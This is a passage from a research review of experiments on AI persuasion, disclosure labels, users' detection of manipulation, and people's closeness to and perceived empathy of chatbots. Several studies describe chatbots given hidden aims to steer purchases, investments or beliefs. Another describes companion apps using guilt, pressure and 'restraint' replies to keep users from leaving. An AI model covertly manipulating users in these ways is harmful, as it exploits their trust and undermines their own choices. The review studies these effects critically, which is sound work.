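| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with orders to push sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with orders to push them without anyone noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

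To calculate the detection score, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. A person's score was the share of their picks that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. Most failures happened because people noticed no bias at all. Only 22.3% of those who faced the openly pushy chatbot without labels reported any, but the books picked out by those who did were sponsored 80.1% of the time.

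The warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (the 95% interval runs from a drop of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8). That share was 34.4 points higher with the pushy chatbot than with the neutral one. The warning and labels therefore removed about 17% of the extra influence on the best estimate, and 44% at the upper end of the interval. A halving of the influence, like the one in the British experiment, looks unlikely, though a useful reduction remains possible. The comparison is also slightly weakened because the researchers ran the labelled condition about three weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited people.

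Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. The transcripts offer a plausible reason. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but the habits most closely associated with a sale were adding caveats to the other books on the list or giving them a flat line that offered no reason to read them. A "Sponsored" label identifies the book being promoted but doesn't alert a reader that the four unlabelled descriptions are deliberately lukewarm.

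Participants' choices after the experiment support this account. They could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and they could change their minds once the researchers had explained everything. The share keeping the book then fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had dealt with a persuading chatbot. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels, as if they too had learned something new from the explanation.

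When the chatbot had to hide its purpose, its sales of sponsored books fell by about 20 points, because it couldn't praise one book and criticise the rest as freely without arousing suspicion. It still sold nearly twice as many as the search engine, and hardly anyone could say which books it had favoured. These users couldn't apply persuasion knowledge because they didn't realise they needed it.

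### A bank's bonus

Disclosure failed most clearly in an experiment where participants faced a choice with a right answer. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people first decided how much to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two providers of the same index fund. Provider A charged 2 units per payment and took 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units per payment and took 3%.

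Which provider pays more depends on the size of the payments, not on how the market performs. Provider A charges 2 units and then 9% of what is left, while B charges 6 units and then 3%. A is better for someone who invests 50 units, leaving 43.7 compared with 42.7 for B. B is better for someone who invests 100, leaving 91.2 compared with 89.2 for A. The two are equal at about 67 units. Without advice, 64% of people chose the better provider.

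The researchers gave other participants a chatbot that they had secretly told to favour one provider, again chosen at random. When it favoured the better provider, 87.2% of these participants chose correctly, compared with only 34.4% when it favoured the worse one. The 52.8-point difference measures the chatbot's influence on their choices.

Another group used the same chatbot but learned that it belonged to their bank, and that their choice of provider would affect the bonus of another participant, who represented the bank. The pull in this group was 54.8 points. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the disclosure could have reduced the pull by about 7 points at most, so this negative result is much firmer than the one for sponsored books.

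However, this result comes from a rather weak disclosure. Greubel and colleagues did not tell investors which choice would trigger the bonus, or that the chatbot had instructions to favour one provider. An investor who took the conflict of interest seriously would not have known which way to correct for it. The bank's name may also have had an effect. If it made the chatbot seem more competent while the bonus made it seem less trustworthy, the two effects could have cancelled out.

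Human advisers who could earn a similar bonus had a pull of only 31.3 points, and investors knew about that bonus in the same vague terms. People can evidently resist advice from someone with a financial stake to some extent. But because every human adviser had a bonus, the experiment doesn't show whether the disclosure helped investors resist.

### What separates the successes from the failures?

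| Study | What people learned | Direction named? | Stated an opinion or choice beforehand? | Reduction in influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot's goal, method and instructions | Yes | Yes | About 50% |
| Orchinik and Rand | Chatbots can have instructions to persuade | Only for some | Yes | About 48% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT leans towards the other party | Yes | Yes | 23% to 28% |
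| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI systems can be biased | No | Yes | None found |
| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot promotes certain books, which carry labels | Yes | No | About 17%, not significant |
| Greubel and colleagues | The bank's bonus depends on the choice | No | No | None found |

Specific disclosures generally worked better, but telling users which way the chatbot was trying to sway them was not always enough. The shop's labels identified the exact books the chatbot was promoting and had little effect. Nor was it always necessary, since Orchinik and Rand's general warning left out the direction and worked about as well as their specific one.

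Whether people learn of a deliberate attempt to persuade them seems to matter more. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning described bias as a flaw that remains despite the developers' efforts, and people behaved as before. Orchinik and Rand's explained that someone can instruct a chatbot to manipulate its users, and people became harder to persuade. People can forgive a flaw in a helpful tool, but a chatbot that may have been told to manipulate them may seem like an opponent. The partisan warnings fit this explanation fairly well, since they made ChatGPT seem to favour the other side even though they described the bias as inadvertent. The bank's customers learned who might profit, but nobody told them that the chatbot was working towards that end.

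This can't explain the bookshop, where people did learn that the chatbot would promote certain products. But the shoppers also had no position to defend. In the political experiments, people had stated an opinion a few minutes earlier, so a suspicious participant could keep it. A suspicious shopper still had to choose a book, and almost everything she knew about the options came from the chatbot. The investors were in a similar position, with two unfamiliar funds and a confusing set of fees. Being good at the task gave them little protection. Among investors for whom B was the better provider, 87.7% chose it without advice, but fewer than half did so when a chatbot favoured A.

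The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that people's initial support for a policy changed how the disclosure affected their anger and counterarguing. They did not report testing this for persuasion itself, and opposing a policy is not quite the same as having a firm opinion about it.

The political and commercial studies also measured different things. AI labels tend to change people's judgements more than their behaviour, as *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) also notes. A warning may likewise make people more guarded when they give their opinions, but not when they choose something. The stakes could matter too. A shopper who noticed the label had little reason to object, because a sponsored novel may be just as enjoyable as any other. But the investors lost money when they followed bad advice, and they were no better protected.

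A more direct test would be to ask some shoppers, but not others, to choose a favourite book before the chatbot made its recommendations, and then show half of each group its full instructions. If having a position to defend is what matters, seeing the instructions should protect shoppers with a favourite much more than those without one.

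## Can people tell when a chatbot is manipulating them?

Users who get no disclosure have to spot manipulation themselves. This should be easiest when the chatbot manipulates them openly, as some companion apps do when a user tries to leave. These apps offer conversation with an AI friend, partner or confidant. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six of them respond when users say goodbye.

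### Replies to a goodbye

Most people close a chatbot without saying goodbye, but some do say it, as they would to a person. De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot website, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer datasets. The share was above half in some of the longest conversations. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, so the app has a chance to respond before they go.

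The researchers had GPT-4o play the user to see how the apps respond. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The examples below are invented.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
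| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | "It's not even ten! Nobody goes to bed this early." | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | "The evenings are so empty without you." | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | "Where are you going? Who will you be with?" | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at a reward for staying | "Shame, I'd just written a poem about you." | 15.5% |
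| Restraint | Treats the user as needing permission to go | "*Locks the door.* I'll decide when we're done." | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user hadn't said it | "So what did your sister do next?" | 3.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a reply could combine tactics.

PolyBuzz used at least one manipulative tactic in 59.0% of its replies, Talkie in 57.0%, Replika in 31.0%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, is designed for wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation. It produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

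De Freitas and colleagues point out that the other five apps earn more when people stay longer. That gives the companies a motive, but the audit can't show that anyone told the chatbots to behave this way. On several apps the researchers talked to popular fictional characters, and a character written as a jealous lover might try to stop the user from leaving because the role calls for it. The researchers also decided for themselves what counted as manipulative, although they almost always agreed with each other.

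Studies often merge three possible reactions to a manipulative reply. Noticing means recognising the reply as an attempt at manipulation. Disliking means thinking worse of the chatbot or the company because of it. Resisting means the attempt doesn't change what the user believes or does.

### Why people stay

In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, then said goodbye when the researchers told them to. The companion replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics, which did not include ignoring the goodbye. They could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, imagined that they used the app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

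| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 45.6 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43.0 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 73.8 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60.2 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 47.9 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70.0 |

Every tactic kept people chatting longer than the neutral goodbye did. De Freitas and colleagues asked participants afterwards how they had felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the companion said it had one more thing to tell them. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words that all five tactics produced, but not the extra time, perhaps because people typed a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor the expectation of an enjoyable conversation explained any of the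 effects. These explanations are less certain than the effects, because the researchers did not assign the feelings at random. Someone who stayed to hear the companion's last remark may also have decided afterwards that they must have been curious.

People might need to talk to a chatbot for longer than 15 minutes before it can make them feel guilty. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults talked for about a month to Day, a chatbot with undisclosed conversational goals. One participant stopped teasing Day because it felt "like I was being mean to someone". Another felt bad when Day described its feelings, and changed how they talked to it. The study shows that guilt can affect how people behave towards a chatbot, but it had too few participants to show how often this happens.

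Politeness also delayed people. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In 75.4% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 42.8% they answered politely. One participant reassured a pleading companion with "You take care of yourself too". These people still intended to leave but felt they owed the software a proper goodbye.

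The delays were short and may not reflect what happens at home. The researchers decided when people said goodbye, so some participants may not have wanted to leave. A user who needed to be somewhere would probably be harder to keep in the conversation. But the tactics did not depend on a long conversation beforehand. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out reply worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen.

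People who felt manipulated did not always want to quit. Readers in the separate study rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but only restraint, emotional neglect and pressure to respond made them significantly more inclined to leave the app. The fear-of-missing-out reply held people longest in the experiment but did not significantly raise the intention to quit. It was also the mildest of the five ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"), and a friend might say it innocently. Restraint held people second longest and put them off most. How much people disliked a tactic was therefore a poor guide to how well it worked. The readers had no actual app to delete, so it is unknown whether any of them would have quit.

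### Hidden aims in everyday advice

Users can see the goodbye tactics, but they have little reason to suspect the influence that Shen and colleagues studied in the experiment where people asked a chatbot everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. Their taxonomy, PUPPET, identifies manipulation by how well the influence is hidden, whether it exploits a weakness and whether it is tailored to the person. Whether the manipulation is wrong is a separate question, which depends on whose interests it serves, how vulnerable the person is and whether the result can be undone. A chatbot that secretly steered a lonely user towards old friends would still be manipulating them, but for a better purpose than one that secretly steered them towards a subscription.

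The 1,035 participants, from the US and UK, rated a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of five to ten turns with GPT-4o. For example, people who had asked about investing rated the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. The researchers gave the model a harmful hidden aim, a benign one or none. In half of the six versions, the model also had a profile of the participant.

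Ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points, but this average counts changes in either direction and includes people who talked to the neutral assistant, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation. The odds that someone moved towards the harmful belief are a better measure, and they were about twice as high when the model had a harmful aim. Doubling the odds would, for example, raise a 30% chance to about 46%.

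Software designed to detect manipulation predicted these changes poorly. Shen and colleagues tried nine measures from existing detection methods, and only a general rating of the chatbot's persuasiveness correlated significantly with how far people moved. That correlation was just 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match. Language models did better when asked directly to predict a person's new rating from the transcript and the old rating. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, although even the best model was wrong by about 14 points on average. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores made little difference. Some of the models' success may have come from the old rating alone, since someone who starts at 95 has far more room to move down than up.

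Trained human readers found the tactics hard to identify too. When two of them labelled the same 98 turns, they chose the same label for only 55.1%. They agreed more often, in 13 of 17 conversations, on how strongly the chatbot had pursued a hidden aim overall. It may be easier to sense a chatbot's aim than to identify the sentences that advance it. Users have a harder task than these readers because they are trying to solve a problem of their own and don't know there is anything to find.

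In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave each of 233 participants three imaginary dilemmas, either about money (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or about emotions (such as handling a quarrel with a close friend). In each dilemma, one option was clearly best and the other three were harmful. A harmful fitness tracker, for example, might be far too expensive, probably a scam, or cheap at first but dependent on a subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

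All the assistants ran on GPT-4o and had access to the participant's personality scores. One was instructed to help the participant. The second had a hidden aim. It would earn an imaginary 100 points for steering the participant to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. The third had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and charm.

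| Type of decision | Assistant | Switched to a harmful option | Found the assistant helpful | Mentioned a hidden motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Financial | Hidden aim | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial | Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim | 42.3% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
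| Emotional | Hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for two of the financial groups (35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim), but either way the hidden aim greatly increased the number of bad choices.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are easier to manipulate about money than about emotions, perhaps because they expect a machine to be objective about numbers. The table supports this only weakly. More people switched to a harmful option in financial decisions than in emotional ones, but that was also true with the neutral assistant. Giving the assistant a hidden aim raised the rate of harmful switches by about the same amount for money (33 percentage points, or 27 on the abstract's figures) as for emotions (30 points).

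The list of tactics did not produce more harmful choices, so a company wouldn't need expert knowledge of psychology to steer its users. In the financial dilemmas, the tactics may have made the assistant's motives easier to notice. With the list, 28.9% of people mentioned a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% without it, but almost the same share of each group switched to a harmful option. The groups were too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference in noticing. The researchers also didn't ask about hidden motives, so some people may have been suspicious without saying so. Even so, most people called the manipulative assistants helpful. Similarly, Salvi and colleagues found that few shoppers in the bookshop experiment noticed the bias. Nobody in the dilemmas had real money or a real friendship at stake, so people may have scrutinized the advice less than they would in their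 own lives.

### How well do people know their own resistance?

People tend to think that persuasion works on others. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison called this the "third-person effect" in 1983, because people expect the media to influence "them" but not "me" or "you". In 2002 the psychologist Brad Sagarin and his colleagues described an "illusion of invulnerability" to advertising. They found that lessons in spotting misleading advertisements worked better after the researchers showed people that such advertisements had fooled them.

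The evidence about chatbots is less direct, but it suggests that people are poor judges of their own resistance to AI. It doesn't establish that they think they resist AI better than other people do. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which AI assistants argued for wrong answers to questions about physics, logic and probability. Participants also filled in a questionnaire designed to measure how easily they are persuaded. Within each experiment, their scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to how far the assistant persuaded them.

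People who rated themselves as more experienced in a subject were also no better at resisting the assistant's arguments, even though they were more confident in their answers and gave more correct ones. Willingness to think hard seemed to help more than knowledge did. The finding about expertise may not apply to every kind of question. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on AI advice tailored to the user, people who rated their own expertise more highly moved less towards the AI's view.

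Manipulation can also leave people feeling surer of themselves. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Those who got no warning moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, and their confidence in their opinion rose by 11.2 points. A second group, who saw labels exposing the chatbot's tactics during the conversation, moved only 3.3 points, but their confidence still rose by 10.7 points. People's confidence therefore did not indicate whether the chatbot had manipulated them.

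### When people notice but do not resist

The labels in that experiment made people notice the manipulation, dislike the chatbot and resist it, so the three reactions can occur together. But the labels reduced people's trust in the chatbot's intentions more than they reduced people's plans to act on its advice (standardised effect sizes of 0.84 and 0.52). Smith and colleagues warn that a person may recognise manipulation and still follow the advice.

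The researchers also read all 1,927 messages that people in the labelled group had sent. Of these, 40.5% contained no pushback, although this includes the first few messages, sent before any labels appeared. People disputed what the chatbot said in 28.4% of messages, but questioned its motives or accused it of manipulation in only 4.6%. Those who pushed back least moved furthest towards the chatbot's goal. Those who disputed its claims or expressed doubt moved less, but there was no clear link between accusing it of manipulation and the direction in which people moved. Such accusations were rare, and people chose their own responses, so this is only weak evidence that disputing a chatbot's claims works better than accusing it of manipulation.

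*Annie, Are You Okay?* describes a wider gap between noticing influence and resisting it. The AI tailored its case to some people's circumstances, and they easily noticed the tailoring (a very large effect size of 1.46). They also reported feeling more influenced, but noticing seemed to produce little resistance. One explanation in the paper is that people who know little about a subject have few grounds for contesting an argument that fits their own situation. Someone can recognise that an adviser is pushing one option without knowing whether another would be better. The tailoring may also have made the advice more useful, in which case following it was not necessarily a failure to resist.

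People can sense that a chatbot is steering a conversation without having seen its instructions. Yun and colleagues gave the chatbot Day two hidden styles, one that persisted with a topic and one that kept changing it. Participants often felt the effects, and one said that Day had "railroaded" the conversation. Many pushed back by ending chats early or insisting on choosing the topic, and one answered Day's questions with questions of her own. When the researchers later revealed Day's goals and its notes on each user, some participants felt empowered, while others felt disenchanted.

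### When people resist but do not notice

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether people noticed manipulation and whether they resisted it. They asked 150 Americans to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot. The chatbot had been instructed to make ten manipulative moves, such as praising a hotel that had a lower rating and a higher price than its neighbour. Participants could click a flag beside any message they thought was manipulative.

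Eighty percent of participants flagged none of the manipulative messages, although the manipulation was not especially well disguised. Two of the researchers checked a sample without knowing which messages contained planned manipulation, and each found it in 45 of the 51 that did. Unlike the participants, the researchers were looking for manipulation and had definitions of it. Some participants may also have noticed something odd but not clicked to flag it.

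One group of 30 received a brief warning whenever a monitoring program, drawn as a cartoon dog, detected possible manipulation. They followed the chatbot's suggestions 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% in the group without warnings, and 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50%. But they flagged only slightly more messages (4.3% versus 3.7%) and did not report seeing more manipulation overall.

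People may have flagged few messages because they saw little point in marking one when a cartoon dog was already barking at it, but that wouldn't explain why they didn't report more manipulation afterwards. The warnings may have made people pause and compare the hotels without convincing them that the chatbot was trying to manipulate them. With only 30 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest rise in awareness.

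Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite another result as a sign that noticing manipulation and resisting it are different. Participants were most likely to flag messages in which the chatbot pretended to have human memories or feelings, yet they followed 73.3% of the suggestions that came with them. The low flagging rate weakens this evidence. Participants flagged only 14% of those messages, so most of the people who followed the suggestions had not flagged anything. A comparison between individuals is more informative. People who did better on a test of spotting false news headlines flagged somewhat more of the manipulative messages, but they followed the chatbot's suggestions about as often as everyone else.

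## Does being told it is an AI weaken emotional closeness?

Most of the experiments so far measured what people believed or chose. The assumption that knowledge protects users also applies to feelings, since it implies that people who know they are talking to a machine will not form a bond with it. Several research teams have tested this at the start of a relationship, when people exchange their first messages with a stranger or a chatbot.

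### Separating the words from the label

To isolate the effect of being told that a message came from an AI, researchers vary the true author and the stated author separately. Suppose someone writes about a painful break-up and gets a reply. Either a human or an AI wrote it, and the researchers attribute it to either a human or an AI, which makes four combinations, two with false labels. Comparing only an honestly labelled chatbot with an honestly labelled human would leave two possible explanations if people felt closer to the human. The human may have written warmer messages, or people may have felt less close to the chatbot because they knew its messages came from a machine.

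Like the persuasion experiments, this design measures the label effect. It also measures an author effect by comparing people who read different authors' words under the same label. This comparison shows how effective the AI's words are when the label doesn't favor either author. The four groups also show whether an AI label weakens the effect of one author's words more than the other's.

### Fifteen minutes of questions

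Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) used this design in two linked experiments with 492 university students in Germany, reported in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. They adapted the Fast Friends Procedure, in which strangers build closeness by taking turns to answer increasingly personal questions. Each student first swapped basic facts, such as name, age and subject of study, with an unseen partner of the same gender, then answered eight questions, reading the partner's answer after each one. Some students got small-talk questions, while others got "deep talk" questions on subjects such as their most treasured memory or what they valued most in a friendship.

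The researchers had collected the human answers in advance from students in a laboratory. They got the AI answers by asking Google's PaLM 2 model to invent six students and reply as them. Random pauses of a few seconds made the exchange seem live, although participants had no live partner. At the end, participants showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which represented themselves and the partner. More overlap between the circles meant greater closeness.

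| Conversation | Stated partner | Closeness after human answers | Closeness after AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | Human | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Deep talk | Human | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| Deep talk | AI | about 3.7 | about 3.7 |

The figures in the last row are rough calculations from the published averages.

When students thought their partner was human, the AI's answers produced more closeness in deep talk than real students' answers did. In small talk, the real students' answers produced more closeness, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kleinert and colleagues had predicted that human answers would produce more closeness overall, with the largest advantage in deep talk.

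The paper's title adds that the AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The averages fit this, since the AI's 0.63-point lead disappears in the last row. But the test of whether the label changed that lead was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

The evidence for an overall effect of the label is clearer. After deep talk, average closeness was 4.17 among students who thought their partner was human and 3.72 among those who thought it was an AI. This 0.45-point difference is small (d of about 0.25). A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.85 points, so the true reduction could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate.

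Closeness grew under both labels. Students had also rated it just before the eight questions, and from there it rose by 1.21 points under the human label and 1.03 under the AI label, about 85% as much. More than half of the final gap was therefore probably there before the personal questions began, so the AI label seems to have lowered initial closeness more than it limited later growth. This is only a rough reading of the averages. Kleinert and colleagues based their main tests on the final scores because they wanted to capture people's initial attitude to an AI as well.

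### Why did the AI's answers work, and why did the label matter?

Kleinert and colleagues think the AI did well because it disclosed more about "itself". They measured self-disclosure with a program that scores text by the share of words about the self, emotions and other people. The AI's deep-talk answers scored 38.0 and the human ones 32.3. Students felt somewhat closer to partners whose answers scored higher (correlation 0.24). An AI has no reason to hold back as people often do with strangers, who might react badly or misuse what they learn.

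This explanation is plausible but uncertain. There were only twelve sets of deep-talk answers, six by humans and six by the AI, so any other difference between the AI's answers and the humans' could have produced the same correlation. The human writers were also told to answer each question within 90 seconds, which may have made them less forthcoming than they would be with someone they wanted to befriend.

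The effect of the label needs a different explanation, because students read the same answers under both labels. Those who thought they were talking to an AI wrote less, 182 words on average compared with 198, and people who wrote less felt less close. Kleinert and colleagues take this as a sign of lower motivation, but students may also have written less because they felt less close. A simpler explanation may be that the partner claimed to be a 25-year-old student, and a treasured memory is less touching if the reader thinks a program made it up. The AI label also weakened the charity chatbot Jessie's appeal about raising children in Syria, perhaps for the same reason.

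The experiment differs from ordinary chatbot use. The partner's answers were fixed in advance, so the partner couldn't respond to anything the student had written. PaLM 2, which is far behind current models, produced its answers in February 2024. For both reasons, a chatbot today might create more closeness than this one did, with or without a label. The conversation also lasted only about 15 minutes, and the researchers excluded people who had mental health problems or were in psychiatric or psychological treatment, some of whom might turn to a chatbot for comfort.

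The evidence on closeness also comes only from students' own reports. Kleinert and colleagues had planned to measure trust through behavior, in a game played for real money, but 47.4% of participants handed over the maximum amount, which left too little variation to compare the groups.

### Does the label make words feel less caring?

Much more research has examined perceived empathy, meaning how far people feel that someone understands them and cares. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), an early and influential study, separately varied whether a human or an AI wrote replies about people's own difficult situations and which of the two people were told had written them. The AI's messages made people feel more heard than human messages did, but people felt less heard if they believed an AI had written to them. When the labels were truthful, the two effects roughly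 cancelled out.

Later work has also found the label effect. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025) report nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, who rated identical AI-written messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had sent them. The effect appeared with short and long replies, different delays and different language models. It came mainly from messages that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them.

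People can rate a message as less empathic if they believe an AI was even partly involved. Participants in the studies by Rubin and colleagues rated supposedly human replies as less empathic if they suspected that the writer had used AI, although nobody had suggested it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) found that people rated the same medical advice as less empathic when it supposedly came from an AI rather than a doctor (d = 0.27). The difference was almost the same (d = 0.26) when the advice supposedly came from a doctor working with an AI.

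How an answer is labeled seems to matter less than whether a human or an AI wrote it. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, took 65 medical questions from an online forum, each with one answer by a physician and one by ChatGPT. They asked 1,454 Americans to imagine being the patient and rate one answer from 1 to 5.

| Who wrote the answer | Empathy rating when attributed to a physician | Empathy rating when attributed to a chatbot |
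|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

People found an openly labelled chatbot about 0.7 points more empathic than an openly labelled physician. Ratings of trust, quality and liking followed the same pattern. Trained assistants who coded the answers without knowing who had written them found more validation and reassurance in ChatGPT's answers and thought the physicians' answers sounded more rushed.

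Ruben and colleagues point out that these physicians were answering strangers anonymously in their spare time, and may be much warmer with their own patients. The size of the label effect is a little uncertain, because the researchers kept only people who passed their checks, which included remembering the stated author. That left 978 people who had read an answer labeled "physician" and 476 who had read one labeled "chatbot". If the groups started equal, the chatbot group lost far more people, and those who remained may not have been typical.

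Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found an even weaker label effect with relationship advice. In their first experiment, 641 people rated texts by humans and by GPT-4 that earlier readers had judged the most human-sounding. Whichever label it carried, the AI's advice scored higher for recognising the other person's feelings and for wanting to help, but not for seeming to share those feelings. The label made no significant difference to any of these three ratings. Its effect on ratings of the advice's overall quality was closer to significance, meeting the usual threshold but not the stricter one the researchers had set.

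The raw differences from the three crossed experiments can be set side by side:

| Study | What people rated | Gain when an AI wrote the words | Loss when the label named an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinert and colleagues | Closeness after deep talk (nine steps) | 0.34, not significant | 0.45 |
| Ruben and colleagues | Empathy of medical answers (1 to 5) | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| Festor and colleagues | Recognition of feelings in advice (1 to 5) | 0.52 | 0.12, not significant |

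The author effect was three or four times as large as the label effect when people rated empathy in a text, but no larger when they rated their closeness to a partner. One likely reason is that readers can judge whether a reply shows understanding from its words, while feeling close to a partner depends more on who or what the partner is. Rubin and colleagues' findings fit this explanation, since the label mattered most for messages that claimed to share someone's feelings. Still, three experiments with different scales and participants are too few to confirm it.

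The author effect also depends heavily on which humans the AI is compared with. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared GPT-4 with trained crisis hotline volunteers. On a 5-point scale, readers rated the AI's replies as more compassionate by 0.83 points without labels and 0.38 points with truthful ones, so the labels removed about half of the AI's lead. However, the volunteers were used to helping people by telephone, and the raters were judging replies to someone else's troubles.

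### Choosing a human but rating the AI higher

Outside a laboratory, people usually choose where to look for sympathy. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants in four studies choose between a human and an AI. In the first three, participants imagined situations such as finding, on a visit, that their father had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a reply from a deck truthfully marked "HUMAN" or "AI". The fourth study asked 148 people to describe six situations from their own lives and say whether they would like to hear from a human or an AI. About eight hours later, participants began returning to read replies to one or two of those situations.

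People chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, yet in all four studies they rated the AI's replies as more empathic or of higher quality. They also thought the AI had put in more effort. On a seven-point scale, they rated the AI's empathy 0.83 points higher in the second study but only 0.18 points higher in the third, where the human replies came from people selected or trained for their empathy. The difference was 0.26 points when people read replies about their own lives.

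Wenger and colleagues call this a paradox, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. People may want a human reply because someone spent time on them, even if the reply is less well worded. Participants also didn't consistently rate the AI's replies above the best human ones for how authentic they felt or how connected they felt to the author. And participants rated only the replies they had asked for, so they may have chosen the AI for the problems it suited best, which would inflate its ratings.

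The preference for humans was also far from universal. In the fourth study, 48% of people chose a human for most of their situations, 26% chose the AI for most, and the rest split their choices equally. All the human replies came from strangers, so the study doesn't show how many people would choose an AI over a friend.

### The comfort of not being judged

In some situations, knowing that a chatbot is a machine makes its support more effective. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) had 600 people imagine that their boss had been rude to them for arriving late. Everyone then heard the same recorded message of support, supposedly from either a coworker or an AI. Those who thought the message came from an AI worried less about what the supporter thought of them (3.00 compared with 3.45 out of 5) and felt less anxious (3.19 compared with 3.73). A second study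 of 1,099 people found the same pattern when the human was a stranger on a support hotline.

Both studies date from 2021, before ChatGPT, but a later one used a live chatbot. Raveendhran and Foulk had 499 people talk to GPT-4o about a real unpleasant encounter, and told about half of them that it was a trained hotline worker. The chatbot exceeded people's expectations of empathy by a wider margin when they knew it was an AI. But they had expected much less empathy from a machine, so this doesn't mean they found it more empathic than the supposed human.

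Similarly, in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026), employees of a technology company valued a stress-management chatbot for being nonjudgmental but had mixed reactions to its expressions of empathy. An AI label may therefore make people feel both less cared for and less exposed. Feeling less exposed could encourage them to confide more, which might build attachment, but the evidence that they confide more is weak. In another of Raveendhran and Foulk's studies, people said they could express negative emotions more freely to an AI, but their messages contained no more emotional language.

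### What a first meeting can show

People can feel some closeness to something they know is a machine, even in a first conversation. In the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, the AI label lowered closeness by less than half a point on a nine-step scale, and closeness still grew. But choosing a slightly more overlapping pair of circles after 15 minutes is very different from needing a chatbot's company, and none of these studies measured emotional dependence.

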